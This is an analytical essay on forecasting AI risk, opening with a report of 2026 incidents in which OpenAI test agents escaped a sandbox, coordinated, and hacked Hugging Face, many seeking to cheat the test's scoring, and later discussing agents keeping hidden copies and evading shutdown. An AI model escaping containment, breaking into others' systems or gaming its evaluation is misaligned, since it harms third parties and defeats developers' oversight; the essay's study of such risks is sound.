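In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The company had switched off some of its safeguards for the test. A large group of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of the environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed some days later that its models had carried it out.

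OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. Two researchers from METR and one from the safety organization Redwood Research spent six days on the case and published a 91-page report, according to Platformer. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of those were trying to learn more about how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

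Other companies then reported cases of their own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to organizations' systems. Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The same testing contractor, Irregular, was involved in incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. The basic facts are not in serious dispute, since the companies have admitted them despite the embarrassment.

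Their significance is disputed. Some experts quoted in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* think OpenAI is wrongly blaming the technology, and the company clearly did fail to contain its own test. But poor containment only explains how the agents got out, not why they attacked another company. The safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn told Scientific American that hacking a third party was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

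Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research urged people worried about AI not to overclaim. In a post reproduced in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he wrote that he suspected OpenAI had given some of the models no training in how to behave well. If so, the attack is weak evidence about whether such training works.

### Did anyone predict it?

Forecasters on Metaculus expected something like the 2026 incidents, but later. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) asked when an AI would get into systems outside its designated environment. In July 2025 the median forecast was July 2028. By November it had moved to November 2028, with a 25% chance of the event happening before April 8, 2027. If the 2026 incidents count, the event came more than two years before the median date, and before the April 2027 date too. Only 16 people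 had made a forecast, though.

Over those four months, the median moved about four months later. We would expect this from forecasters who think the event is equally likely in any given month, so they had apparently seen no sign that it was getting closer.

Other crowd forecasts look better, mainly because they had easier deadlines. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) gave a 5% chance that this would happen before 2025. The question opened only about three weeks before the end of the year and resolved "no". For the same event before 2033, the Metaculus community gave 95% in October 2024, and Manifold's market on the same question, *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, stood at 88% the following April. By 2026, the questions with the 2033 deadline could only have resolved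 "yes", so this early success overstates the forecasters' accuracy.

None of these crowds is sorted by camp. Apart from the probabilities that FRI's 2023 participants gave for certain warning signs, neither camp seems to have published a dated probability that AI agents would break into real systems by 2026. We therefore can't calculate a likelihood ratio, and claims that one side predicted this rest on arguments and memories.

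The best of those claims comes from Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, he writes that nothing about the attack was "conceptually new or surprising". AI 2027 had argued in April 2025 that training agents to succeed at tasks would make them pursue success in ways their developers did not intend, and the attack fits that argument well. The argument deserves some credit, because many people had thought that language models would just imitate helpful humans. But it covered only why agents might misbehave, not when or how badly, so someone who expected only petty cheating on tests could have made it too.

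Some concerned people were surprised. Cotra, who had come third in AI Digest's 2025 survey, writes that the incident was "far more severe than I expected" and lists five things she had wrong when she began investigating, such as her assumption that a few agents had escaped separately. Her account suggests that at least one skilled forecaster in the concerned camp had underestimated the danger, but her earlier expectations are not on record as probabilities. She now thinks that by about the end of February 2027, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company against its wishes. That prediction may be hard to judge, because agents could have the ability without using it or use it without anyone noticing.

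### More incidents, or more people looking?

Yearly incident counts are an unreliable measure of forecast accuracy because they depend on how hard people look for incidents. Anthropic found its three incidents by searching old records after the attack on Hugging Face became public. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* suggests that OpenAI came forward partly because Hugging Face already had. If Hugging Face had stayed silent, a forecaster who predicted no serious incidents in 2026 might have looked right for months.

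Incident counts also grow with use. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 47,000. At that rate, Anthropic would have about 30 incidents if it did ten times as many runs, even if no model had become more dangerous. Forecasting the rate would avoid this problem, but outsiders rarely know how many runs there were.

Databases have the same weakness. Kapoor and Narayanan compared their 78 election cases with a list of 133 from the German Marshall Fund, which began collecting in September 2023. The lists cover different periods and include only fakes that somebody noticed, so neither number is a good measure of how many deepfakes there were. The databases also treat very different events as equivalent. In the best-known American case, a Democratic consultant commissioned a phone call in a copy of Joe Biden's voice that urged people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. He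 said he wanted to raise the alarm about AI, so the incident resulted partly from an attempt to warn about the harm.

Money lost is a better measure than a count, but still a flawed one. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects $31 billion in 2026 if AI progresses rapidly and $25 billion if slowly. Extending the recent trend gives about $27 billion. The FBI's total covers crimes with and without AI, and it rises when more victims come forward, so a result of $29 billion would do little to settle who was right about AI.

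### What exactly counts?

A broadly worded question can also resolve the same way for very different events. The attack on Hugging Face plausibly satisfies the Metaculus question about unauthorized access, and so would an AI that a criminal gang had sent to attack a hospital. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data*, a market based on work by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, is stricter. It requires a deployed system that acts on its own initiative, and it excludes laboratory demonstrations. The Hugging Face agents would probably not qualify, because OpenAI was only testing them.

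Both wordings are defensible, but the looser one includes accidents that better test environments might have prevented, and the stricter one could miss a dangerous tendency because it appeared in a test. The count is even harder to interpret because one contractor was involved in tests at four companies, so the incidents may share a flaw in how the tests were set up.

An event can also narrowly miss a forecast's criteria. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

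### When people act on a warning

People who heed a warning may prevent what it predicted. The developers of the strongest models have restricted who can use them because they worry about how well the models can hack. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* suggests that these restrictions are probably why the models' help in finding and fixing flaws has so far outweighed the harm they have done to cybersecurity. A forecast of a wave of attacks using these models might therefore have come true if anyone had been able to use them.

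The defence that precautions averted the predicted harm needs evidence, since anyone whose forecast failed can use it. One test is to look at warnings that nobody heeded. When Meta released its LLaMA language model in 2023 despite critics' warnings of a flood of misinformation, Kapoor and Narayanan found no sign of large-scale voter persuasion using it or other language models. Precautions can't explain why that forecast failed. They may partly explain why there was less harm than predicted in 2024, because Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering election questions late in the US campaign, and regulators fined the consultant behind the fake Biden call $6 million. But cheap editing tools remained available to everyone, so preventing AI fakes would not have prevented deception.

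Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by giving two probabilities, one if companies restrict a model and one if they don't. We could then score the forecast whose condition was met.

### One large harm or many small ones

The number of incidents is also a poor guide to how much harm they do. Suppose 99 of every 100 AI incidents cost $100,000 each and the other costs $10 billion. That one incident causes nearly all of the damage, but there is a 90% chance it won't be among the first ten. Someone who forecast the number of incidents perfectly could still be wrong about the total harm by a factor of a thousand.

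The economist Tyler Cowen took the Hugging Face incident as a reason to worry somewhat less. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that a mild first symptom is no reason to relax about cancer. He is right that one mild incident is weak evidence, since both camps should expect most early incidents to be mild. But his comparison assumes that AI incidents would grow into catastrophes, which is what the camps disagree about. Nobody has watched that happen, whereas doctors know how cancer progresses from seeing many patients.

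Forecasts with a severity threshold are more useful. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts gave a median of 62% and superforecasters 70%, while the public gave 35%. The experts thought the most likely causes were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. That implies only about a 16% to 18% chance of one by then, so five years without one would match what both groups expected.

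## Can the camps agree beforehand on what would change their minds?

When a forecast comes due, people can still argue about what the outcome means. After the attack on Hugging Face, Cowen worried somewhat less and Alexander objected, but they had not agreed beforehand on a standard for settling the dispute. Adversarial collaboration is meant to avoid such disputes. Opponents first show that they can describe each other's views fairly. Then, often with a neutral umpire, they agree on which evidence would move each of them towards the other before looking at it.

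The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the method "adversarial collaboration". In 2001 he and a critic, Ralph Hertwig, published experiments they had designed together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They disagreed about a well-known error in which people judge a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Hertwig thought the error would disappear if the question asked how many women out of a hundred fit each description. Both men agreed on the tests and recorded their predictions, but still interpreted the results differently.

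### Eight weeks of argument

FRI's 2023 project applied the method to AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues chose eleven skeptics who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. For the concerned group, they looked for eleven safety researchers and generalists who would probably put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 above 10%. The selection was imperfect, since two of the concerned participants started at 9% and 4%, and two of the skeptics at 3% and 1.5%.

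The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the main question in dispute. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 candidate cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour.

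This work barely changed the two groups' estimates. The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six were reacting to the news rather than to the skeptics. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typo.

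One skeptic told an opponent that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change his mind, and that if they did, he would almost certainly raise his forecast. He then realized that his current forecast must therefore be too low, and raised it tenfold.

In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written, which suggests that the groups didn't simply misunderstand each other. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed an important exception. The skeptics' list left out the concerned group's argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The skeptics argued the reverse, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out, so each group treats a different outcome as the default. One concerned participant explained that skeptics get a low probability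 of extinction by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it, while the concerned get a low probability of survival in the same way.

Another reader thought that the failure to persuade the skeptics counted heavily against the concerned group. If an argument can't persuade smart people with proven forecasting records, he wrote, it is probably not strong enough to overcome the poor record of long arguments about the future. He added that safety researchers have more to lose by changing their minds, since their work matters enormously if they are right. But the skeptics' arguments also failed to persuade the concerned group, several of whom had strong forecasting records too. The skeptics had earned their reputations mostly on short-range questions, so their resistance is weaker evidence about a risk that extends to 2100.

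### How much would an answer tell you?

To rank the cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated each question's value of information, which is how much we should expect the answer to reduce someone's uncertainty about catastrophe. For an event with probability p, a standard measure of uncertainty is:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

A person's uncertainty is zero when they assign a probability of 0% or 100%, and highest at 50%. The value of information from a crux is their current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that would remain once the crux resolved.

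Suppose Alice puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. If it doesn't, her estimate must be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 20%. The table uses base-10 logarithms.

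| | Probability of this result | Alice's estimate of the risk | Her uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crux resolves | | 20% | 0.2173 |
| AI shows the ability | 35% | 28% | 0.2575 |
| AI doesn't show it | 65% | 15.7% | 0.1888 |

Bad news would make Alice more uncertain, since 28% is closer to 50%. But her average uncertainty afterwards is 0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1888, or 0.2128, so the question is worth about 0.0045. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.2173, the most she could gain from any question. The crux gives her about 2% of that, which is small but similar to the value of the concerned group's best questions.

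Skeptics have much less uncertainty for a question to remove. For a skeptic at 0.1%, a question can be worth at most 0.0034, about a seventieth of the maximum at 25%. Such a skeptic also can't coherently think they have more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, since a 10% chance of being at 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also report each question's value as a share of the person's maximum. The groups look more alike on that measure. The median concerned participant's best question was worth 5.3% of the maximum, and the median skeptic's was worth 9.5%.

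### When would an answer bring two people together?

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them any closer to agreement. The project therefore used the value of discrimination, which measures how much the answer should reduce their disagreement on average. It is positive if they should end up closer and negative if they should end up further apart. The average combines their disagreement if the event happens with their disagreement if it doesn't, weighted by a compromise between the probabilities they give to the event.

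The best crux by this measure was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate autonomously, acquire resources and evade deactivation. This question was the most unifying for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, compared with only seven for the runner-up.

The median pair was a skeptic, Blake, who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant, Yael, who put it at 22.9% (both names are aliases). Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% if METR found these abilities and fall to 19.4% if it didn't, while Blake's would stay at about 0.2% either way. The gap of 22.7 percentage points would therefore grow to 30.3 or shrink to 19.2. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. Using a compromise probability of about 22%, the expected gap is 21.7 points, one point smaller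 than before. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at about 5%.

Even that small reduction depends on whose probabilities we use. If Yael is right that the chance is 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because Yael can't expect to become less worried on average and Blake hardly moves. If Blake is right that the chance is 15%, the expected gap shrinks to about 20.9 points. We should expect the pair to converge only because they disagree about what METR will find. A good crux therefore needs two people who disagree about how likely an event is but agree about what it would mean.

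This crux also brings the groups together unevenly. Most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned group becoming slightly less worried if METR doesn't find these abilities by 2030. The median skeptic would raise their risk estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if METR did find them, but gives that only a 1% chance.

### Why popular topics made poor cruxes

Six questions had no informational value for the median participant in either group. They included whether AI would write published review articles and top-ten apps by itself, whether Democrats and Republicans would split over AI, whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before deploying them, and whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Participants pointed out that the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s, and many saw no clear connection between growth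 and the risk of catastrophe.

Poor wording also spoiled some questions on promising topics. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown whatever their goals. But when FRI asked whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples, one participant replied that this would not be very hard to show, so it would hardly change his view.

Questions about capability had a deeper problem: both groups already expected AI to surpass people at most cognitive work by 2100, so a milestone along the way would surprise neither. For example, the concerned group gave a 65% chance, and the skeptics 70%, that before 2030 AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, one of the tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet. The answer had no informational value for the median skeptic and about half a percent of the maximum value for the median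 concerned participant. Benchmark forecasts therefore mostly test a point on which these camps agreed.

The camps disagreed much more about faster growth in the long run. FRI asked whether world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median skeptic 2%, and every skeptic gave it a lower chance than any concerned participant. It was by far the most informative question for the concerned group. But the participants disagreed about what such growth would mean: ten of the 22 would become more worried about catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their estimates. Some thought it would show that people can control very powerful AI, and others that dangerous AI was close. Learning the answer would therefore probably widen the gap between the camps.

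Among questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether its own kind of expert would change their minds. For skeptics, it was whether the median XPT superforecaster would, in 2030, give extinction from AI at least a 5% chance. If so, the median skeptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise to 1%. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would say they had halved their estimates of the risk. That would lower the median concerned participant's estimate to 6%, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't change theirs.

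Rosenberg and colleagues think participants assumed that people they trust would change their minds only for good reasons, and weren't planning to copy their peers. That is sensible, but "whatever convinces people like me" is a poor test because it leaves the evidence unspecified, so the other camp doesn't know what to look for.

### The 2030 questions so far

The groups did give different answers to some of the questions about dangerous behaviour. Unlike most forecasts of AI harm, these answers are dated probabilities from people sorted by camp, which makes them especially useful. The table shows the median answers to three of the questions, with the likelihood ratios in the last two columns.

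| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | If it happens, favours the concerned by | If it doesn't, favours the skeptics by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 1% | 25 | 1.3 |
| An AI system causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage within three days | 17% | 3% | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| A developer tries to disable or destroy its own AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 6 | 1.4 |

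If none of the three events happens within the decade, the skeptics gain only weak evidence, with a combined likelihood ratio of about 2 in their favour even if we treat the events as independent. Any one of the events happening would be stronger evidence for the concerned group. This doesn't make the questions unfair, since the skeptics gave low probabilities to events that the concerned group also thought would probably not happen.

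The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into companies' systems are relevant to the first question but don't settle it. A "yes" requires an evaluator to conclude that leading models have all three abilities. The models could show these abilities in a realistic test, without using them against anyone. Cotra's prediction about hidden copies of agents in early 2027 comes close to predicting a "yes" nearly four years early, but it doesn't cover acquiring resources or require an evaluator's confirmation.

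Even a "yes" might not convince everyone. A skeptic called James warned in 2023 that AI might have the three abilities only in a very weak form, and that finding them would probably prompt people to improve the safeguards. Some concerned participants partly agreed, saying they would be slightly less worried if evaluators proved able to catch such abilities by 2030. Others would be more worried because powerful AI would seem closer.

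The 2026 incidents come closest to meeting the criteria of the shutdown question. It covers systems that cost at least $10 million to develop, and the behaviour that counts as seeking power includes hacking on the system's own initiative and getting around limits set by developers. The attack on Hugging Face plausibly qualifies. The developer must also try to "disable or destroy" the system, and it is unclear whether stopping hundreds of agents counts if the company continues to offer the model they all run on. But a clear "yes" would hardly narrow the dispute about catastrophe, because the median skeptic's estimate would then be 0.2% and the median concerned participant's 30%.

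The disaster question requires something far worse than a break-in at a few companies. Its short wording also doesn't define what counts as AI "causing" a disaster. FRI later addressed this in a related question about two successive disasters, the second larger than the first. For AI to count as the cause, more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would have to believe that the harm would not have reached the threshold without AI developed after 2022. A terrorist's use of AI to build a much deadlier weapon could count, but drone attacks that could have happened anyway would not.

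Recent events bear on a few of the weaker cruxes too. The concerned group gave a 10% chance, and the skeptics 2%, that by 2030 an AI would write software that was better than it was at writing AI software, and deploy that software without anyone asking or giving permission. METR reports that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but people are directing that work, so it doesn't meet the condition. Both groups gave a 5% chance that at least 15% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a Gallup poll at the start of 2030. In 2025, about 0.6% named technology of any kind.

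Christiano is one of the five safety researchers whose opinions the concerned group said they would follow. In November 2026 he warned of a possible disaster within six months, which suggests that his fears haven't halved, although the question is about his estimate for 2100.

### How firm are the answers?

With only eleven people in each group, different participants could have produced a different ranking. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven at random from the original participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. For the concerned group, the questions about world growth and the opinions of safety researchers nearly always stayed near the top. The skeptics' best question beat each of the others in about three-quarters of the draws, but the order of most of their other questions was largely due to chance.

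Ten minutes also seems too short for questions this difficult. When participants first considered the two successive disasters, the median concerned participant said the disasters would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. When FRI asked again and recommended spending about an hour, the median answer was 17%, below the group's starting point, so the same disasters now lowered the estimate. Individual answers in the longer exercise still ranged from 6% to 90%.

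Small changes in these answers can greatly change a question's value, because FRI asked participants only what they would believe if an event happened and calculated what they would believe if it didn't. If Alice had said 32% instead of 28%, her estimate without the event would have fallen from 15.7% to 13.5%, and the value of the question would have more than doubled, from 0.0045 to 0.0101. Few people can tell a 28% risk from a 32% risk after ten minutes' thought. Rosenberg and colleagues also discarded thirteen forecasts, about 2% of the total, because the probabilities contradicted each other.

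The medians can also mislead, because they come from different people. In the ten-minute version of the METR question, the concerned participants' median estimate of catastrophe was 20% if evaluators found the dangerous abilities and 12% if they didn't. Nobody whose overall estimate was 25% could coherently hold both views, since an overall estimate has to fall between the two. The calculations for individual pairs, such as Blake and Yael, avoid this problem.

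A more serious problem is that people may not react as they say they will. Concerned participants often expected AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but growing attention to AI risk helped lower several of those estimates during the project, one from 60% to 30%. If people can't predict their own reactions two months ahead, their commitments about 2030 are weak evidence of what would persuade them, though they can still be useful for holding people to account.

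The project may also have understated how much the groups could converge by 2030. FRI asked participants about one crux at a time, never about what they would believe if several surprising things happened together. A skeptic might dismiss one alarming event as a fluke but not three. We can't just add up the effects of separate cruxes, though, because many of them would reflect the same underlying change in AI.

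### Trees, mutual predictions and a joint statement

FRI had already begun work on a method that can represent such combinations. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simplified networks of forecasting questions, in which the probability of one event can depend on whether another has happened. For example, an expert might estimate the chance that AI learns to evade shutdown, then the chance of a major AI disaster if it does and if it doesn't, and finally the chance of extinction along each branch. Comparing two people's estimates at each step shows where their reasoning differs, which a single probability of extinction does not show.

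The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023, with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened to the public the main question of whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. It also published the four indicators that the study had found most informative, each paired with the main question. Asking directly for the risk with and without each event would avoid the calculation that made Alice's answers so sensitive. But no format can make the main question resolve sooner, so nobody will be able to score most of these conditional forecasts for decades.

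Reciprocal scoring partly avoids the wait for predictions to resolve. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes it as challenging top forecasters to predict one another's judgments. Forecasters can then be scored right away, and those who have to predict the other camp's answers have a reason to learn how that camp thinks. However, the method rewards people for knowing what others believe, whether or not those beliefs are true. The FRI participants could also already describe each other's arguments fairly well, but they still disagreed.

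A shared list of questions may also miss the source of a disagreement. *All Forecasting Is Conditional Forecasting* notes that FRI's 2023 project compared people's models of the world by asking many conditional questions about a single outcome, but that people often disagree because they see the world differently. On the growth question, for example, two people could both expect output to rise by 15% in a year, while one pictured AI as a very productive tool and the other as a new species.

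A less formal attempt came in November 2025, when Kapoor and Narayanan published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. The pair had argued in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning roughly AI that can do whatever people can, and that it would not be normal if companies developed and deployed strong AGI in the near future. They expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks soon, while perhaps still failing at mundane tasks, and they agreed that aligning AI with human intentions is an unsolved problem.

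This comes closer to a good crux than most of FRI's questions did, because the two sides disagree about when strong AGI will arrive but partly agree about what its arrival would mean. It also rules out some poor tests, such as counting another beaten benchmark as a win for either side. But the statement includes no probabilities, so we can't calculate how much any event should change either side's view. Agreeing that strong AGI would be abnormal is also much weaker than agreeing that it would be deadly, since FRI's skeptics expected very capable AI without expecting a catastrophe.

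## Do accurate near-term forecasters hold different views on extinction?

Debate barely changed the camps' views in FRI's 2023 project, and many of the questions they agreed to watch won't resolve until 2030. A reader who has to choose between the camps now might trust whoever has forecast best so far. That makes sense only if skill at short-range questions carries over to judgments about the rest of the century, which nobody can check yet. FRI could, however, check whether the more accurate participants in the XPT leaned towards one view of the risk.

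Whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters matters in practice. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the XPT's forecasts as the gold standard for estimating the future risk of a biological catastrophe, but his conclusions about whether scientific progress is worth its dangers depend heavily on which group's forecasts he uses.

### The direct test

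The Forecasting Research Institute divided the participants into quartiles by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions. It then compared the quartiles' median estimates of several risks by 2100, and calculated the correlation between accuracy and each risk estimate. The medians showed no consistent pattern across the quartiles. If good forecasters tend to be skeptics, the medians should have fallen as accuracy rose. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

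This is enough to rule out a strong relationship in the sample. With 169 people, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.15 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. If the underlying correlation between people's scores and their risk estimates had been 0.3, FRI would have had about a 98% chance of finding a significant correlation. So the XPT supports neither the claim that good forecasters dismiss the danger nor the claim that they share the concerned camp's fears.

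But a score on 38 questions is a poor measure of skill. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) simulated forecasting contests and found that even 100 questions are too few to reveal differences in long-term accuracy, because luck in the outcomes outweighs them. Suppose 38 independent events each have a true probability of 50%. One forecaster's probabilities are always 10 points too high or too low, and another's are always 15 points off. The second forecaster would get the better Brier score about a third of the time.

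Luck in the scores also weakens the correlation we can expect to observe, which is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the share of score variation that reflects lasting skill. If that share were a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as 0.15, and FRI would have only about an even chance of finding it significant. Nobody knows the actual share. All participants were also scored on the same 38 outcomes, which adds to the uncertainty.

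The participants may also have been too similar in skill. Members of the educated public who answered the same questions scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the questions could distinguish people of very different ability. But experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, so their roughly tenfold disagreement about the risk of extinction from AI couldn't produce much of a correlation between accuracy and extinction forecasts.

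Most of the questions weren't about AI, either. People who worry about AI may also tend to expect rapid change in other technologies, as the experts did. If so, their errors about climate technology could have offset an advantage on the AI questions. Using only the few AI questions would avoid this problem but leave even less evidence.

Before FRI had scored the questions, its research director, Ezra Karger, said in an interview that he expected "a muddy picture" from the results (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). FRI had already compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and their short-run forecasts were surprisingly similar. Similar forecasts get similar scores whatever happens, so the test was unlikely to favour either side.

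Karger compared the problem to distinguishing a flat line from an exponential curve near its start. He said forecasts did differ on some questions, such as the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024. The median expert predicted about $65 million and the median superforecaster about $35 million. Karger expected both to be too low and the superforecasters to be further off. But experts who predicted higher costs didn't seem to hold very different views on risk from experts who predicted lower ones.

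A commenter on FRI's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that several of the strongest performers in the blogger Scott Alexander's forecasting competitions, including Metaculus and the forecasting team Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. That is a reason to doubt that skilled forecasters are always skeptics, but the commenter conceded that there were only a few cases, that community ties could explain them, and that he might have noticed them because he was worried about AI himself.

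### Extreme only about the distant future

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the tournament report, found that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not particularly extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. This seems less neutral than the null result but doesn't contradict it, because the accuracy of forecasts about 2100 can't yet be judged.

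Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when they are less likely to be embarrassed. Somebody who exaggerates what AI will do by 2024 may soon look foolish, which isn't a risk with forecasts for 2100. This could also explain why four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, barely moved either side, even though ideal reasoners looking at the same evidence should have learned something from each other.

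But the pattern could appear without any such bias. The camps may expect similar things over the next few years and disagree about what happens after powerful AI arrives. If the risk were constant, a 20% chance of catastrophe between 2022 and 2100 would imply only about a 0.6% chance in the first two years. A forecaster who expects most of the danger to come after a breakthrough would give an even lower number for those years, so her short-range forecasts could look ordinary.

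FRI collected some evidence on this in a survey after the tournament. It asked participants how likely human extinction would be by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. It also asked how likely extinction would be if, by 2070, world output in some year exceeded its previous record by more than 15%. The table compares these answers with the same people's estimates of extinction from AI without either assumption.

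| Assumption | Median superforecaster | Median expert | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Explosive growth by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |

Both groups give higher estimates when they assume AGI arrives, but most of the gap between them remains, which supports the idea that they disagree about what AGI would do. The gap narrows more when they assume explosive growth, so part of the disagreement seems to be about how much AI will change the economy. One participating superforecaster guessed that about half the dispute over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful AI would become. These figures are rough because only 21 to 23 experts answered and the survey defined extinction less carefully than the tournament had.

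The 2023 follow-up supports the same conclusion, because its concerned and skeptical groups both expected AI to surpass people at most cognitive work by 2100. Disagreement about the consequences of powerful AI therefore better explains why the forecasts diverge only at long range. But confirmation-seeking could still have helped create that disagreement, because nobody has yet been able to check their beliefs about what happens after AGI against experience.

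The same suspicion applies to skeptics. A person who gives extinction by 2100 a one-in-a-million chance is as safe from embarrassment as one who gives it 30%. Whether skeptics look extreme depends partly on whether estimates are compared by difference or by ratio. If the typical estimate is 1%, an estimate of 20% is 19 percentage points away, while an estimate of 0.001% is less than one point away. But the first differs from the typical estimate by a factor of 20 and the second by a factor of 1,000.

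The finding about other people's forecasts is harder to explain by disagreement over AGI alone. It might reflect the common habit of assuming that others think as we do. Someone convinced by the case for a high risk will probably expect other informed people to be convinced too, whether or not her forecasts will be scored. If strong skeptics underestimated other people's forecasts to a similar degree, the error would not be limited to the concerned group.

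FRI also found that participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which fits neither explanation neatly. Different beliefs about AGI wouldn't produce that pattern unless people thought AI would make the other dangers worse. Karger suggested that people may differ more generally in how fragile they think the world is. If so, a person's estimate of extinction risk from AI depends partly on their view of history and institutions, which benchmark questions barely test.

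An experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could ask similar people the same long-range questions, but tell some of them, truthfully, that a panel would publicly review their reasoning within a month. If people seek confirmation more when they don't expect to have to justify their forecasts, those told about the review should give less extreme forecasts. If the camps just have different beliefs about AGI, the review should make little difference.

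### Scoring people on how well they predict each other

FRI used reciprocal scoring for the XPT's questions about dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would forecast. FRI scored them on how accurate those predictions were, and paid bonuses to participants who scored well and wrote persuasive explanations.

Reciprocal scoring assumes that a skilled group's forecast is a reasonable guide to the truth. Participants have to predict that forecast by working out what well-informed people would conclude from the evidence, which discourages careless answers. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposed the method as one part of a larger plan that would still hold forecasters accountable for their short-term accuracy.

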